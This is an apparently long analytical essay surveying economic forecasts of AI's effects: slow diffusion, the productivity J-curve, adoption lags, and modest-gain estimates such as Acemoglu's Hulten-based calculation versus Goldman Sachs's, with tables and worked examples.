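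Research on management supports the idea that organisations slow adoption. *The Deployment Wall* (2026) cites Everett Rogers's theory of how innovations spread, according to which most failures occur when an organisation tries to put a technology into practice, after deciding to adopt it. But generative AI needs less preparation than most technologies. Anthropic's *Economic Index report* (2025) attributes the speed of adoption partly to AI's use of existing digital infrastructure and partly to people being able to use it by typing or speaking, without special training.

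Narayanan and Kapoor answer that deployment is different from diffusion. A company can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but the economy changes only if they use it for long enough and for something that matters. They give the example of ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Almost a year after OpenAI released the first of these, fewer than 1% of users tried one on any given day.

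Later events weaken this example. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 with a feature that chose the kind of model automatically, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves report that use of thinking models rose dramatically. Use rose because people no longer had to learn the habit of choosing a model. Some of the delay that looks like human slowness must therefore come from poor design, which developers can fix quickly.

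History supports the argument less than the comparison with electricity suggests. Of the three cases, only electricity spread slowly mainly because manufacturers took time to reorganise, and part of that delay came from old factories that were still worth keeping. A firm that adopts a language model has no building to replace, although old software and procedures can last just as long, as they have in air traffic control.

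Critics also point to how quickly generative AI has spread so far. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, close to 53% of the population adopted it within three years, a faster spread than that of the personal computer or the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed out that earlier comparisons of this kind ignore how many hours people use AI, and that a personal computer was expensive while a chatbot costs little or nothing to try. They doubt that technologies spread faster now than they used to.

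The deepest disagreement is over whether AI could remove the obstacles itself. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) sets out the case that it could, because a sufficiently capable system might adapt to each organisation, learn on the job and solve the problems of its own deployment. Cotra suggested more specifically that if models became as good as people at noticing their own errors and learning from a few examples, they might become reliable without years of testing in each field. Models in 2025 were worse than people at both, though superhuman at some other tasks. Narayanan agreed that a long delay isn't logically necessary, and called it only the most likely outcome.

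Narayanan and Kapoor reply more fully in their September 2025 guide that many of the limits lie outside the AI system, so a better design can't remove them. This is more convincing for some limits than for others. A more capable model could well make fewer mistakes and pick up a firm's unwritten habits, but it could not make a patient's five-year survival observable after one year, and legislatures would still set their own timetables. Progress in models will therefore shorten the delay much more if unreliability causes most of it than if trials and laws do. Narayanan and Kapoor give good examples of both kinds of limit but don't measure how much of the delay each causes, and the length of the delay depends on that.

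They have another reason to expect gradual effects, even if adoption is quick. Once a machine does a task cheaply, the task loses much of its economic value, and people move to work that nobody has automated yet. They think people would still have jobs even if a model could do everything people do for a living today, because the jobs would have changed. They expect much of the new work to consist of telling AI systems exactly what to do and supervising them. This assumes that people will remain better at such work, or that others will insist on human workers.

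### Hanson's shorter argument

The economist Robin Hanson reaches a similar conclusion in a short blog post, *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow*, where "GPT" stands for general-purpose technology. Steam, electricity and personal computers each took decades to have large effects, because people had to reorganise their work and build up equipment and skills around them. Hanson argues that AI belongs to the same group, so it will take decades too.

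Hanson's favourite precedent is the internet boom of the late 1990s, when enthusiasts announced a new economy in which the old rules no longer applied. Just before the crash of 2000, Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian explained in their book *Information Rules* how old economic principles applied to much of that economy. Hanson thinks they and other traditional economists were basically right, because the internet had big effects, but much later than enthusiasts predicted. He also counts four booms since 1900 in which share prices and excitement about automation rose together. Three ended around 1929, 1973 and 2000, and he expects the present one to end soon. Hanson worked as an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993 and admits to believing the hype of an earlier boom.

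Some people who know this history still expect AI to be quicker. Hanson quotes Andrew McAfee, who expects generative AI to take effect faster than steam or electricity did because it can spread over the internet and people can use it in ordinary language. Hanson replies that adding economic value takes far more than being online and using language, and that many firms have struggled to do it.

Hanson says that seeing the big picture doesn't require following the technical details. Ignoring them protects the forecast from excitement about each new model. But someone who ignored them would be among the last to notice if AI differed from electricity in some way that mattered, such as being able to do part of the reorganising itself. The stock-market cycles add little evidence, because an investment crash, such as the one the internet survived in 2000, is a poor guide to how useful a technology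 will be.

### How the view changed in 2025 and 2026

In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor explained that by "normal" they didn't mean dull or predictable, as many readers had assumed. They think the social effects of powerful technologies are very hard to predict, and they gave chatbots as an example. Most observers hadn't foreseen how many people would turn to AI companions, while the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections hadn't materialised. Technical progress seems easier to forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor credit Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, with "eerily accurate" predictions in 2021 about the technology, but say his predictions about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction.

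They also corrected people who had adopted their view because GPT-5 disappointed them. Their forecast never depended on models ceasing to improve, so neither a weak release nor a breakthrough is evidence for or against it. They cared about the long chain of causes between a new capability and its effects on society, and they thought anyone who accepted that chain already agreed with them. They admitted that this made the thesis sound almost tautological, and it does, because nearly everyone accepts that a model has to be used before it can change the economy, including people who expect the change within five years. People disagree about whether it will take decades.

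In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor were fairly dismissive of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors. They thought the field was far from achieving it, and that it wouldn't remove the external obstacles anyway. In a footnote, they added that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if self-improvement happened.

By November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) had announced a research organisation, STABL, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. STABL will regularly test whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research. In the first results, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers outright. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

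In the same piece, Kapoor and colleagues call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They still see people and organisations as the bottleneck, but put more emphasis on what to do about it. If AI speeds up drug discovery, for example, clinical trials will hold back the benefits because they take years. Kapoor and colleagues ask whether computer simulation could replace some testing, and how regulators would have to change to allow it. They also criticise people who defend existing institutions for their own sake, citing resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

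The 2025 essay gave several reasons why AI research itself might be slow, but Kapoor and colleagues now expect fast progress. Their forecast of slow economic change therefore depends almost entirely on institutions changing slowly. If institutions can be reformed, as Kapoor and colleagues hope, the delay is partly a matter of choice, and anyone who predicts that it will last decades is also predicting slow reform.

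### What would count against it

Cotra and Narayanan discussed several observations that would be hard to reconcile with the slow view. Cotra proposed a general assistant, available in 2025 or 2026, that could send emails and book flights well enough, out of the box, for people to want to use it. Narayanan agreed that this would be a big shift. Such an assistant faced half a dozen barriers, including unreliability, cost and attacks that hide instructions in what the model reads. If all of them were overcome within a year or two, even for one application, Narayanan would want to know how. Neither speaker defined "well enough", so people can still argue over whether today's agents qualify.

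As evidence against his view, Narayanan himself suggested a practical skill that a model had learned almost entirely in the laboratory, such as driving a car or drafting an effective legal complaint after talking to the client. That would undermine the claim that AI has to learn from slow experience in the world. Cotra also asked what it would mean if AI companies began to defer to their own systems across broad areas, letting them lead teams and move large sums of money. Narayanan said this would be very strong evidence.

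All of these would be early signs. Hanson would instead watch economic growth and the share of people in work, which measure the outcome itself but change late and for many other reasons. A few more years of ordinary growth wouldn't settle the matter, since electric motors had hardly affected productivity by 1900 either. Hospitals would provide a more direct test. If most were routinely using a new diagnostic model within a year or two of its first successful trial, with better results for patients, it would be hard to argue that medicine must take decades to adapt to AI.

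## The view that AI repeats the pattern faster

Some economists accept nearly all of the history that Hanson, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on, but still expect AI to raise productivity sooner. They agree that a general-purpose technology doesn't raise productivity much until firms reorganise around it, but they think firms will do this faster with AI than they did with electric motors. Andrew McAfee, the MIT researcher whose optimism Hanson disputed, makes the fullest case in *Generally Faster* (2024). He wrote it during a fellowship at Google, which sells generative AI.

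McAfee attributes electricity's long delay to the time it took to build power networks and reorganise factories, and he expects both steps to be shorter this time. The internet and the devices already exist, so a developer can release a new model as quickly as a web page, and everyone gets the improvements at once. Modern software is also modular, with standard connections that let developers combine programs easily, whereas earlier computer systems often needed long and expensive integration projects. People instruct generative AI in ordinary language, so beginners can get useful results straight away, although using it well takes practice.

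For McAfee, the most convincing evidence is that the gains have already begun. In one study he cites, call-centre workers with an AI assistant resolved 14% more issues per hour, and the benefits started to appear within a month. He predicted that generative AI would begin to have transformative effects before the end of the 2020s.

Most of this concerns how easily people can get and try AI. Only the point about modular software directly concerns reorganisation, and it covers only the technical part. McAfee himself expects the greatest benefits to come from rethinking whole organisations, which he said in 2024 was just starting. He expected this to be quick by historical standards, but the studies he cites measure single tasks, so they can't show how quickly organisations will change.

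### Are adoption lags getting shorter?

Economists have tried to measure whether technologies now spread faster than they used to. They define a country's adoption lag as the number of years between a technology's invention and its arrival in that country, and they infer the arrival date from how use grew afterwards. In simplified form, the equation is:

log of use = a + bt + c × ln(t − τ − D)

Here t is the current year, τ is the year of invention and D is the lag, so t − τ − D is the time since the technology arrived. Because of the logarithm, going from two years to four adds as much to the curve as going from twenty to forty. If use is still multiplying quickly, the technology must have arrived recently. The term a measures how intensively a country uses the technology. It moves the whole curve up or down without changing its bend, so economists can distinguish late arrival from light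 use.

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) applied this approach to 15 technologies in 166 countries. They found an average lag of 45 years, with shorter lags for newer technologies. In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a 2026 working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo extended the work to 31 technologies and found an average lag of 41 years. The table gives some of their results.

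| Technology | Counted from | Mean lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 |
| Rail freight | 1825 | 75 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

Steam, electricity, computers and the internet fall in the order McAfee would expect. Solar power and electric cars don't, partly because of the choice of start dates. Fink and colleagues count solar power from a cell made at Bell Labs and electric cars from a General Motors prototype, but 4G from its commercial launch in Norway. If they had counted 4G from 1973, their date for the mobile phone, its lag would be about 38 years, close to the 39 years they give for the petrol car.

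The internet's date is also debatable. A blog post on the same line of research, Marginal Revolution's *If technology has arrived everywhere, why has income diverged?* (2018), questioned the choice of 1983. Counting from 1969, when the first computers joined the internet's predecessor, ARPANET, would make the lag 20 years. But electricity's date can be moved back too. McAfee dates the American patent on the electric motor to 1837, and counting from then makes electricity's lag 94 years. With both earlier dates, electricity's lag is about five times as long as the internet's, instead of eight. So the lag does seem to have shortened, but nobody can say precisely by how much.

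The newest technologies probably spread more slowly than they appear to. The data end in 2023 and leave out countries that haven't yet adopted a technology, so one launched in 2009 can't show a fifty-year lag. For mobile networks, Fink and colleagues also count everyone within reach of a signal, whether or not they own a phone.

Much of the shortening happened outside rich countries, which is a more serious problem for forecasts about them. Over a century of inventions, the estimated lag fell by about 70% in developing economies and by about half in advanced ones. In advanced economies, the date of invention explains only a fifth of the variation in lags. The average lags for old technologies are long largely because ships and spinning machines were slow to reach poor countries.

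The adoption lag in these studies ends when a technology arrives. The United States had electricity from the start of Edison's business in 1882, so its lag was about zero, but American factories took some forty years after that to become much more productive. Generative AI's lag is close to zero wherever people can open the right website, but we can learn little from that about how long firms will take to reorganise.

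The date a technology arrives in a country also matters less than it once did for differences in income between countries. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere*, Comin and Mestieri (2022) found that differences in adoption lags explain a significant part of why incomes diverged in the nineteenth century, whereas in the twentieth the cause was how intensively countries used the technologies they had. The internet is an extreme case. It reached countries within six years on average, but Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use it less than half as intensively as advanced ones.

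### The productivity J-curve

From 2005 to 2016, American output per hour grew by an average of 1.3% a year, less than half the rate of 1995 to 2004, even though machine learning was improving fast by 2016. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox* (2017), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson considered much the same three explanations that David had listed for computers (exaggerated hopes, gains missing from the statistics, and delay), and a fourth, that a few firms might have captured the gains while others wasted money trying to get a share. They thought delay was the most important. An economy needs time to build up enough of a new technology for it to matter, and firms need time to work out and make the complementary investments (training, new procedures and reorganisation) without which the technology doesn't pay.

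Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson later argued, in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2019), that official statistics understate productivity growth during the wait and overstate it when the payoff arrives. This happens because complementary investments are mostly intangible, so statisticians rarely record them as investments.

Suppose a firm has 100 staff, each of whom makes 100 units a year. For simplicity, this example ignores the firm's buildings and machines. The firm reorganises around AI, and ten of the staff spend a year doing nothing but rewriting procedures, training their colleagues and changing who is responsible for what. The other ninety make 9,000 units, down from the usual 10,000. A statistician divides 9,000 by 100 workers and finds that productivity has fallen by 10%.

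But the ten made a redesign that the firm will use for years, in place of the 1,000 units they would otherwise have produced. Syverson points out in an essay for the Economic Innovation Group (2026) that if such a team had put up an office building instead, standard accounts would have counted the building as output. Counting the redesign the same way brings output back to 10,000 units, so productivity hasn't changed.

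The next year all hundred return to production, and the new arrangements let them make 10,200 units. The extra 200 are a reasonable return on a risky investment of 1,000. Measured productivity rises 13%, from 90 to 102, but this time the figure is too high. The redesign is now capital that helps make the product, as a new machine would, but the statistician doesn't know it exists and credits the extra units to greater efficiency.

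| | Before | Redesign year | Year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff making the product | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| Units made | 10,000 | 9,000 | 10,200 |
| Productivity as measured | 100 | 90 | 102 |
| Productivity with the redesign counted | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The last row is total factor productivity, which accounts for capital as well as labour. It stays flat because the redesign was worth exactly what it cost. If AI made the redesign worth more than it cost, true productivity would rise too, and measured productivity would rise even more. Part of any later boom would therefore be an accounting correction, even though the extra goods are real.

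In a whole economy, firms start at different times. If a tenth of all firms went through this process each year and the gains lasted, measured productivity would be 1% below its old level in the first year, back at that level in the sixth year, and 2% above it in the eleventh, after the last firms had finished. The dip would be shallow but last five years, even though each firm would finish the process within a year.

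Statistics understate productivity growth when firms' uncounted investment grows faster than their existing stock of it, and overstate growth when that investment slows. The errors cancel once the two grow at the same rate. In the United States, research and development creates a lot of intangible capital, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that it causes almost no net error because companies have invested in it steadily for decades.

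*The Productivity J-Curve* uses stock market values to estimate the size of investments that nobody records. Research from 2002 had found that each dollar of a firm's computer equipment was associated with about $11 of market value, with a standard error of about $4. Investors seemed to be paying for the new ways of working that came with the computers. On this basis, the journal version of the paper (2021) puts American total factor productivity at the end of 2017 at 15.9% above the official level, after adjusting for computer hardware and software. Most of the gap came from software.

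Belgian data provide better evidence that individual firms go through such a dip. In *Unveiling the J-curve*, Bijnens, Konings and Putseys used records of transactions between businesses to measure what firms spent on software, research, design, training and organisation. They found a J-curve within firms, and returns on this spending well above those on ordinary inputs. Their data cover intangible investment in general, so the result supports the mechanism but doesn't show that AI will follow it.

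Brynjolfsson and colleagues concluded that AI couldn't explain most of the slowdown in American growth. For AI to account for the whole shortfall in 2017, firms would have needed to make between $2.70 and $4.10 of uncounted investment for every dollar of recorded spending on AI. They considered that plausible for that year, but AI spending had been several times smaller a few years earlier, when growth was already slow. They thought AI might soon begin to distort the growth figures.

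### Does faster access shorten the redesign?

McAfee's argument addresses only part of the delay, as the example of the hundred staff also shows. If AI is so easy to get that every firm starts its redesign in the same year, measured productivity falls 10% for one year, and then the economy gets the full gain. Easy access removes the delay caused by firms starting late, but it doesn't shorten the time each firm needs. If every redesign took five years, the full gain would take at least five years to arrive, and the dip in productivity would be deeper if all firms started at once.

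Software is a useful precedent because people can copy it cheaply and send it over a network. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that its J-curve began in the 1990s and had still not turned upwards in 2016, when the statistics were understating productivity growth by 0.86 percentage points a year. The main reason was that firms kept buying more software, so the delay doesn't prove that any particular firm was slow. It does show that the investment phase can last for decades, even with a technology that spreads easily. Generative AI is also still improving, which gives firms a reason to redesign their work more than once.

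In their 2017 paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues argued that the more far-reaching the restructuring, the longer the delay. Anyone who expects AI to be both more important than electricity and quicker to take effect would therefore have to show that AI speeds up reorganising enough to outweigh the larger amount of reorganising to do.

In McAfee's example, a group of business-school professors was building an online game about entrepreneurship. They had an AI system play the part of a student, recommend improvements and produce prototype web pages, then revise the pages while the group met to discuss them. Work that had taken one to two weeks took a day. AI sped up this redesign, but the professors were changing their own web pages, so they didn't have to retrain a workforce, settle who was liable for mistakes or wait for a regulator. How much AI shortens the delay depends on how much of a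 typical reorganisation is like building the game and how much is like the hospital's decision about who answers an alert at night.

The call-centre result also supports McAfee's view because the workers improved without any redesign of the company, and gains of that sort would offset some of the dip. Electric motors brought early savings too, but these were tiny because coal was a small part of a factory's costs. Wages are a much larger share of an office's costs, so early savings from AI could pay for some of the reorganisation while it is under way.

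### A theory that needs dates

A forecaster who believes in the J-curve can explain slow growth as the dip and fast growth as the rise. Syverson writes in a 2026 essay that with earlier technologies the period of understatement could last well over a decade, so even persistently slow growth alongside wide use of AI would not show that AI was having no effect. He also thinks it is too early to say with much precision where AI is on the curve. These claims follow from the theory, but if we count from ChatGPT's release in late 2022, slow growth could hardly count as evidence against the theory before the mid-2030s.

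Brynjolfsson has answered this objection with a bet against the economist Robert Gordon, who thinks the great age of productivity growth is over. Brynjolfsson wins if output per hour in American private business outside farming grows by more than 1.8% a year on average from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. McAfee (2026) notes in *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here* that growth averaged only 1.1% in the 2010s, so Brynjolfsson was predicting growth more than 60% faster. Fourteen forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave him a 66% chance in *Will Private Nonfarm business productivity growth average over 1.8 percent per year*. In early 2026, Brynjolfsson wrote that the "harvest phase" was beginning.

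The bet can refute a forecast about growth, but it can't show that AI was the cause. Even Gordon expected the pandemic to raise productivity a little by pushing firms to digitise and reorganise, according to *The Coming Productivity Growth* (2021). Rock, who also expects Brynjolfsson to win, told McAfee that the AI now affecting the figures is probably the machine learning of the 2010s, and that generative AI is still too new to appear in them. If Rock is right, Brynjolfsson could win before generative AI had any measurable effect. His win would then be evidence that machine learning took about a decade to raise productivity, much less time than electricity took, but the timing for generative AI would still be a guess.

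Brynjolfsson and colleagues also reply that the hidden investment should be detectable before it pays off. If spending on a technology doesn't create significant intangible assets, they say, it isn't a general-purpose technology at that point, and the J-curve gives no reason to expect a later surge. This makes the theory testable during the dip. But their main way of measuring those assets relies on share prices. If investors are too excited about AI, inflated share prices will make firms that spend heavily on it appear to have valuable new ways of working even if they don't.

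Spending records like the Belgian ones avoid that problem and would allow a more precise forecast than the national bet. An economist could predict, for instance, that firms which spent the most on reorganising around generative AI in 2025 and 2026 will first fall behind similar firms and then overtake them by 2030. If they never caught up, the prediction would be wrong even if the national average were strong.

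## The view that AI will bring a modest, one-time gain

People who compare AI with electricity expect a large economic gain eventually, whether they think AI will spread slowly or quickly. Some economists doubt that the gain will be large. They think AI will make a limited set of tasks cheaper, leaving the economy slightly richer but growing at about its old rate.

### Light bulb, dynamo or microscope

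In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily and colleagues compare AI with three inventions that affected growth in different ways. Electric light let people see their work better and have fewer accidents, so output per hour rose as workplaces installed it. Once they all had it, it brought no further gains. The dynamo, which generates electricity, led people to redesign factories and invent new products, so new gains kept arriving as the earlier ones faded. The compound microscope made research more productive.

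If output per hour grows by 1.5% a year and a technology like the light bulb adds 5% to it over ten years, growth rises to about 2% for that decade and then falls back to 1.5%. With a technology like the dynamo, growth stays near 2% for as long as people keep finding new inventions to build on it. A technology like the microscope can also keep growth higher, by making new ideas easier to find.

Baily and colleagues found some evidence for each comparison. In trials, generative AI sped up particular tasks, such as programming and answering customers, which is all we would expect from a technology like the light bulb. Yet over 80% of the firms using it told McKinsey that it had no tangible effect on company-wide earnings. Productivity also grew only modestly while machine learning, cloud computing and smartphones were maturing. If the effect of those technologies is now fading, generative AI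 will have to contribute as much as they did just to keep productivity growing at its current rate.

The comparison with the dynamo depends on follow-up inventions, and there are many. Models can now turn a robot's camera images into instructions for each of its joints, and some product designers set up systems that generate many workable designs instead of drawing them one at a time. The comparison was weaker on adoption, which was still mostly confined to large corporations.

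As evidence that AI is a microscope, a tool that helps people make discoveries, Baily and colleagues note that scientists send Anthropic's Claude about seven times as many requests as their share of the workforce would predict. But scientists sent 6.4% of all requests, and only 0.9% of all requests were for scientific discovery, so they mostly wanted help with something else. Patents on AI also rose by half after 2017, but this shows that people were inventing more AI, not that AI was helping them invent. Early drafts of the paper cited a study in which AI greatly sped up the discovery of new materials, but the university of the study's author later questioned the work. Baily and colleagues call the case for the microscope strong, which seems generous because most of their evidence shows only that researchers use AI.

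"Generative AI at the Crossroads: Light Bulb, Dynamo, or Microscope?" concludes that generative AI resembles both the dynamo and the microscope, and expects it to make a noteworthy contribution to output per hour. The paper doesn't say how quickly this will happen, but notes that computing's gains were spread over decades.

### Acemoglu's calculation

The best-known modest forecast comes from Acemoglu (2025), *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, which the MIT economist first circulated in April 2024. The paper uses a version of Hulten's theorem, which relates cost savings in one part of an economy to productivity in the whole. If tasks that make up 5% of the economy become 10% cheaper, total factor productivity rises by 5% of 10%, or 0.5%.

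Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, break Acemoglu's calculation into four inputs:

| Input | Value | Source of the value |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to AI, as a share of GDP | 19.9% | ratings of what language models could do in each occupation |
| Share of those tasks worth automating | 23% | a study of computer vision, software that interprets images |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | the average of two trials, one of writing (40%) and one of customer service (14%) |
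| Labour's share of the cost of those tasks | 57% | Acemoglu's estimate |

A task counts as exposed if a language model, with suitable software built around it, could at least halve the time it takes. Multiplying the first two inputs gives 4.6%, the share of the economy that AI would affect within ten years. Multiplying the other two gives a cost saving of 15.4% on the affected tasks. The product of these two results is 0.71%, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. The 0.71% figure appears in the first draft's abstract, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024).

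Acemoglu thought even this might be too high. The trials covered tasks that are easy to learn, in which it is clear whether the worker succeeded. Many other tasks depend heavily on context and have no objective measure of success that a model could learn from. Allowing for these harder tasks lowers the productivity gain to roughly 0.05 percentage points a year, the figure in MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*. Total output would rise more than productivity, by 1.1 to 1.6% over the decade.

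The second input is the weakest. The 23% is the share of vision tasks that American firms could profitably automate at the costs of the time, so using it for a whole decade assumes that AI doesn't get cheaper. Aghion and Bunel found from the same study that the share would reach about 50% in ten years if costs fell by 22% a year, as computing costs recently had, and about 80% if costs halved every year. Vision may also be a poor guide to language models, because a factory that wants cameras to check its products needs a custom-built system, while an office can start using a chatbot the same day.

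Aghion and Bunel also preferred a higher exposure figure of 60%, from a study that rated the abilities each job requires instead of its tasks. They raised the labour saving to 40% by including a trial in which programmers worked 56% faster. Acemoglu had left that trial out because it tested too narrow a task. The table shows how these changes affect the result, with labour's share kept at 57%.

| Exposed | Worth automating | Labour saving | Productivity gain over ten years |
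|---|---|---|---|
| 19.9% | 23% | 27% | 0.7% (Acemoglu) |
| 19.9% | 50% | 27% | 1.5% |
| 60% | 23% | 27% | 2.1% |
| 60% | 50% | 27% | 4.6% |
| 60% | 50% | 40% | 6.8% (Aghion and Bunel) |
| 68% | 80% | 40% | 12.4% (their upper limit) |

Changing the first two inputs alone raises the result more than sixfold. But the inputs aren't independent. A broader definition of exposure includes tasks that AI helps with only slightly, so it probably shouldn't be combined with savings measured on writers and programmers, whom AI helps a lot. The last two rows are therefore likely too high, and Acemoglu's row is too low if AI keeps getting cheaper.

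Aghion and Bunel based a second estimate on Europe's experience with electricity. Output per hour grew 1.3 percentage points a year faster in 1921–1932, when electricity was spreading, than in 1899–1913. If AI had the same effect, it would add almost twice the 0.68 points a year they got from their version of Acemoglu's formula. They assume in this second estimate that AI is as important as electricity, which Acemoglu disputes.

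### The Goldman Sachs forecast

In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues at the investment bank Goldman Sachs published a far larger estimate, that generative AI could eventually raise annual world output by 7%, or almost $7 trillion.

They started from a US government database that lists the activities in each job and grades their difficulty from 1 to 7. They assumed that AI could do 13 of the 39 kinds of activity, up to level 4, such as working out the interest cost of financing a new building. On that assumption, AI could automate 25% of work in the United States and 18% worldwide. They then sorted American workers by how much of their job AI could do. About 7% would lose their jobs to AI and mostly find new ones that were slightly less productive, 63% would keep their jobs and work faster, and 30% would notice little change.

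Hatzius and colleagues used studies of firms that had adopted earlier kinds of AI to estimate how much faster productivity would grow. Output per worker at those firms generally grew by an extra 2 to 3 percentage points a year. They estimated that AI would add about 1.5 points a year to growth in American output per hour for ten years, and noted that productivity growth had risen by about the same amount after the electric motor and the personal computer. Their estimate fell to 0.3 points if they assumed less capable AI and rose to 2.9 if they assumed more capable AI.

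The 7% figure is for world output and the 0.7% figure is for American total factor productivity, so they aren't directly comparable. A fairer comparison uses American output per hour. *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2025) gives Acemoglu's forecast on that measure as 0.12 percentage points a year. Goldman's is 1.5 points, about twelve times as large.

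Exposure explains little of the gap, because the 25% used by Hatzius and colleagues is only about a quarter higher than Acemoglu's 19.9%. The largest difference is that Acemoglu excluded exposed tasks that wouldn't be worth automating, while Hatzius and colleagues didn't. He kept only 23% of exposed tasks, which cuts his result by a factor of more than four. Together these differences account for a factor of about five and a half, which leaves a factor of a little over two. This division is rough because the two methods use different formulas, but the remainder probably comes from how Hatzius and colleagues measured the gains. In Acemoglu's calculation, workers save 27% of the labour cost on the tasks they do with AI. Hatzius and colleagues assumed that a worker helped by AI becomes more productive across the whole job, year after year. The studies they relied on also covered early adopters,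 firms that may have been growing faster for other reasons.

The global estimate is harder to follow than the US one. Hatzius and colleagues give a global gain of 1.4 percentage points a year for ten years, which would compound to about 15%, but they don't explain why world output would rise by only 7%.

The two forecasts don't cover the same years either. Acemoglu's decade started in 2024, whereas Goldman's starts when about half of all businesses have adopted generative AI. Hatzius and colleagues wrote that earlier productivity booms began about 20 years after the technological breakthrough, which for generative AI could mean the 2040s. So Acemoglu could be right about his decade and Goldman about a later one. The economic historian DeLong takes roughly this position in *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology*. He expects AI to follow the slow course of steam and electricity, and endorses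 Acemoglu's estimate, which he rounds to 1% over ten years.

Goldman's economists were more careful about the 7% than many people who quoted it, and considered it too uncertain to include in the bank's baseline forecasts. A follow-up, Goldman Sachs' *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027*, kept the 25% but put the boost to American growth at only 0.4 percentage points by 2034. In July 2026, one of the bank's economists pointed out that computers took 15 years to show up in the data (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman economist offers a reality check on AI adoption*).

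### What the calculation leaves out

Critics object that Acemoglu fixed his inputs at what AI could do in about 2023. The essay *Contra Acemoglu on AI* organises its criticism around the four ways AI can raise productivity in his model: taking over tasks, helping people with the tasks they keep, improving work that machines already do, and creating new tasks. His 0.7% estimate counts only the first two. It also omits faster research, as does the much higher estimate by Aghion, Bunel and Jaravel, who therefore call theirs a lower bound.

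Hulten's theorem adds up savings on existing tasks, so it excludes gains from new ways of organising production. A similar calculation for electricity in 1890 would have counted only the small saving in coal and left out the single-storey factory and the assembly line.

Acemoglu accepts that new tasks could matter, but when asked where they would come from, he told MIT, "I don't think we know those yet." He also agrees with his critics about what would change the result. According to a summary by MIT Sloan, he wrote that it would change considerably only if AI affected many more tasks within ten years or became better at making discoveries, such as new drugs or materials. He expected neither to happen soon. In a 2024 interview with Goldman Sachs, reported by TheWrap, he questioned the scaling laws, which describe how models improve as developers use more data and computing power, and doubted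 that any transformative application would take hold within a decade. Models have improved very quickly since then, so his doubts about the technology look mistaken, but it is too early to judge his doubts about applications, which cover the years to 2034.

Both calculations omit some effects that would make the gain smaller. DeLong points out that if everyone can write three times as fast, everyone also has three times as much to read. Someone who spends six hours a day writing and two hours reading would, with AI, spend two hours writing and six reading, and still work eight hours. Anyone who spent less than three quarters of the day writing would have a longer working day, but a trial that times one person writing one document can't measure the extra reading.

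### Which inputs have changed since

The estimated saving per task has changed little. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Goldman Sachs had found a median gain of around 30% in two specific uses of AI, close to Acemoglu's 27%. Companies reported these gains themselves, so the 30% may be too high. Goldman Sachs still found no meaningful link between AI adoption and productivity in the economy as a whole.

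Estimates of how many tasks AI affects have risen more. Bontadini and colleagues note that economists at the OECD treat 35% of jobs as exposed, compared with Acemoglu's 20%. *Miracle or Myth?*, by three of those economists, follows Acemoglu's method for its first step and estimates 0.3 to 0.9 points a year, according to the abstract quoted by the blogger himaginary (2025) in *奇跡か伝説か?*. Anthropic applied the same accounting framework to records of what people ask Claude to do and got 0.7 to 1.8 points, as adhikars11 (2026) explains in *AI Economics*. Usage records have an advantage over the 23% figure from computer vision because they show which tasks people find worth giving to a language model. But people choose the tasks that AI does well, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in a high figure.

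Although some newer estimates are high, the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, forecasts a gain of only 1.5% by 2035 and 3% by 2055, according to Apollo Academy's *Academic studies inconclusive about the impact of AI on productivity* (2026). The second 1.5% takes about twice as long as the first, so growth slows, as it would after a one-time gain like the light bulb's.

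Bontadini and colleagues instead expect AI to make both production and invention more efficient, and their estimate of its effect is higher as a result. They estimate that it could add up to 1 percentage point a year to growth in American output per hour and about 0.3 points in Europe. They classify steam and electricity as having improved only the efficiency of production. They also expect AI to matter sooner than steam did because it improves the making of software, which already accounts for about 4% of GDP in some economies. Building steam engines didn't reach that share until the 1860s, about a century after the technology appeared.

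## The view that AI differs in kind from earlier technologies

Bontadini and colleagues expect AI to do more than steam or electricity did, but they still compare it with those technologies. Other forecasters think this is the wrong reference class, or group of past cases to reason from, because no engine could think or design a better engine. They expect AI to change the economy far more than electricity did, and some expect this within a few years.

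### Replacing thought as well as muscle

Engines and motors supplied power, and people decided what to do with it. As machines took over heavy work, workers moved into jobs that needed judgement, skill or conversation. If AI could do those jobs too, and more cheaply, displaced workers would have no obvious jobs to move into. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the economist Charles Jones (2026) accepts that AI is in one sense only the latest general-purpose technology, but sees a case that automating intelligence has broader effects than electricity or semiconductors. In the extreme, AI would do every cognitive task and control robots that do every physical task, all for less than it costs to hire a person.

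This part of the case depends on how wide a range of work AI comes to replace. A system that takes over a tenth of office work is another labour-saving machine, and the history of such machines still applies.

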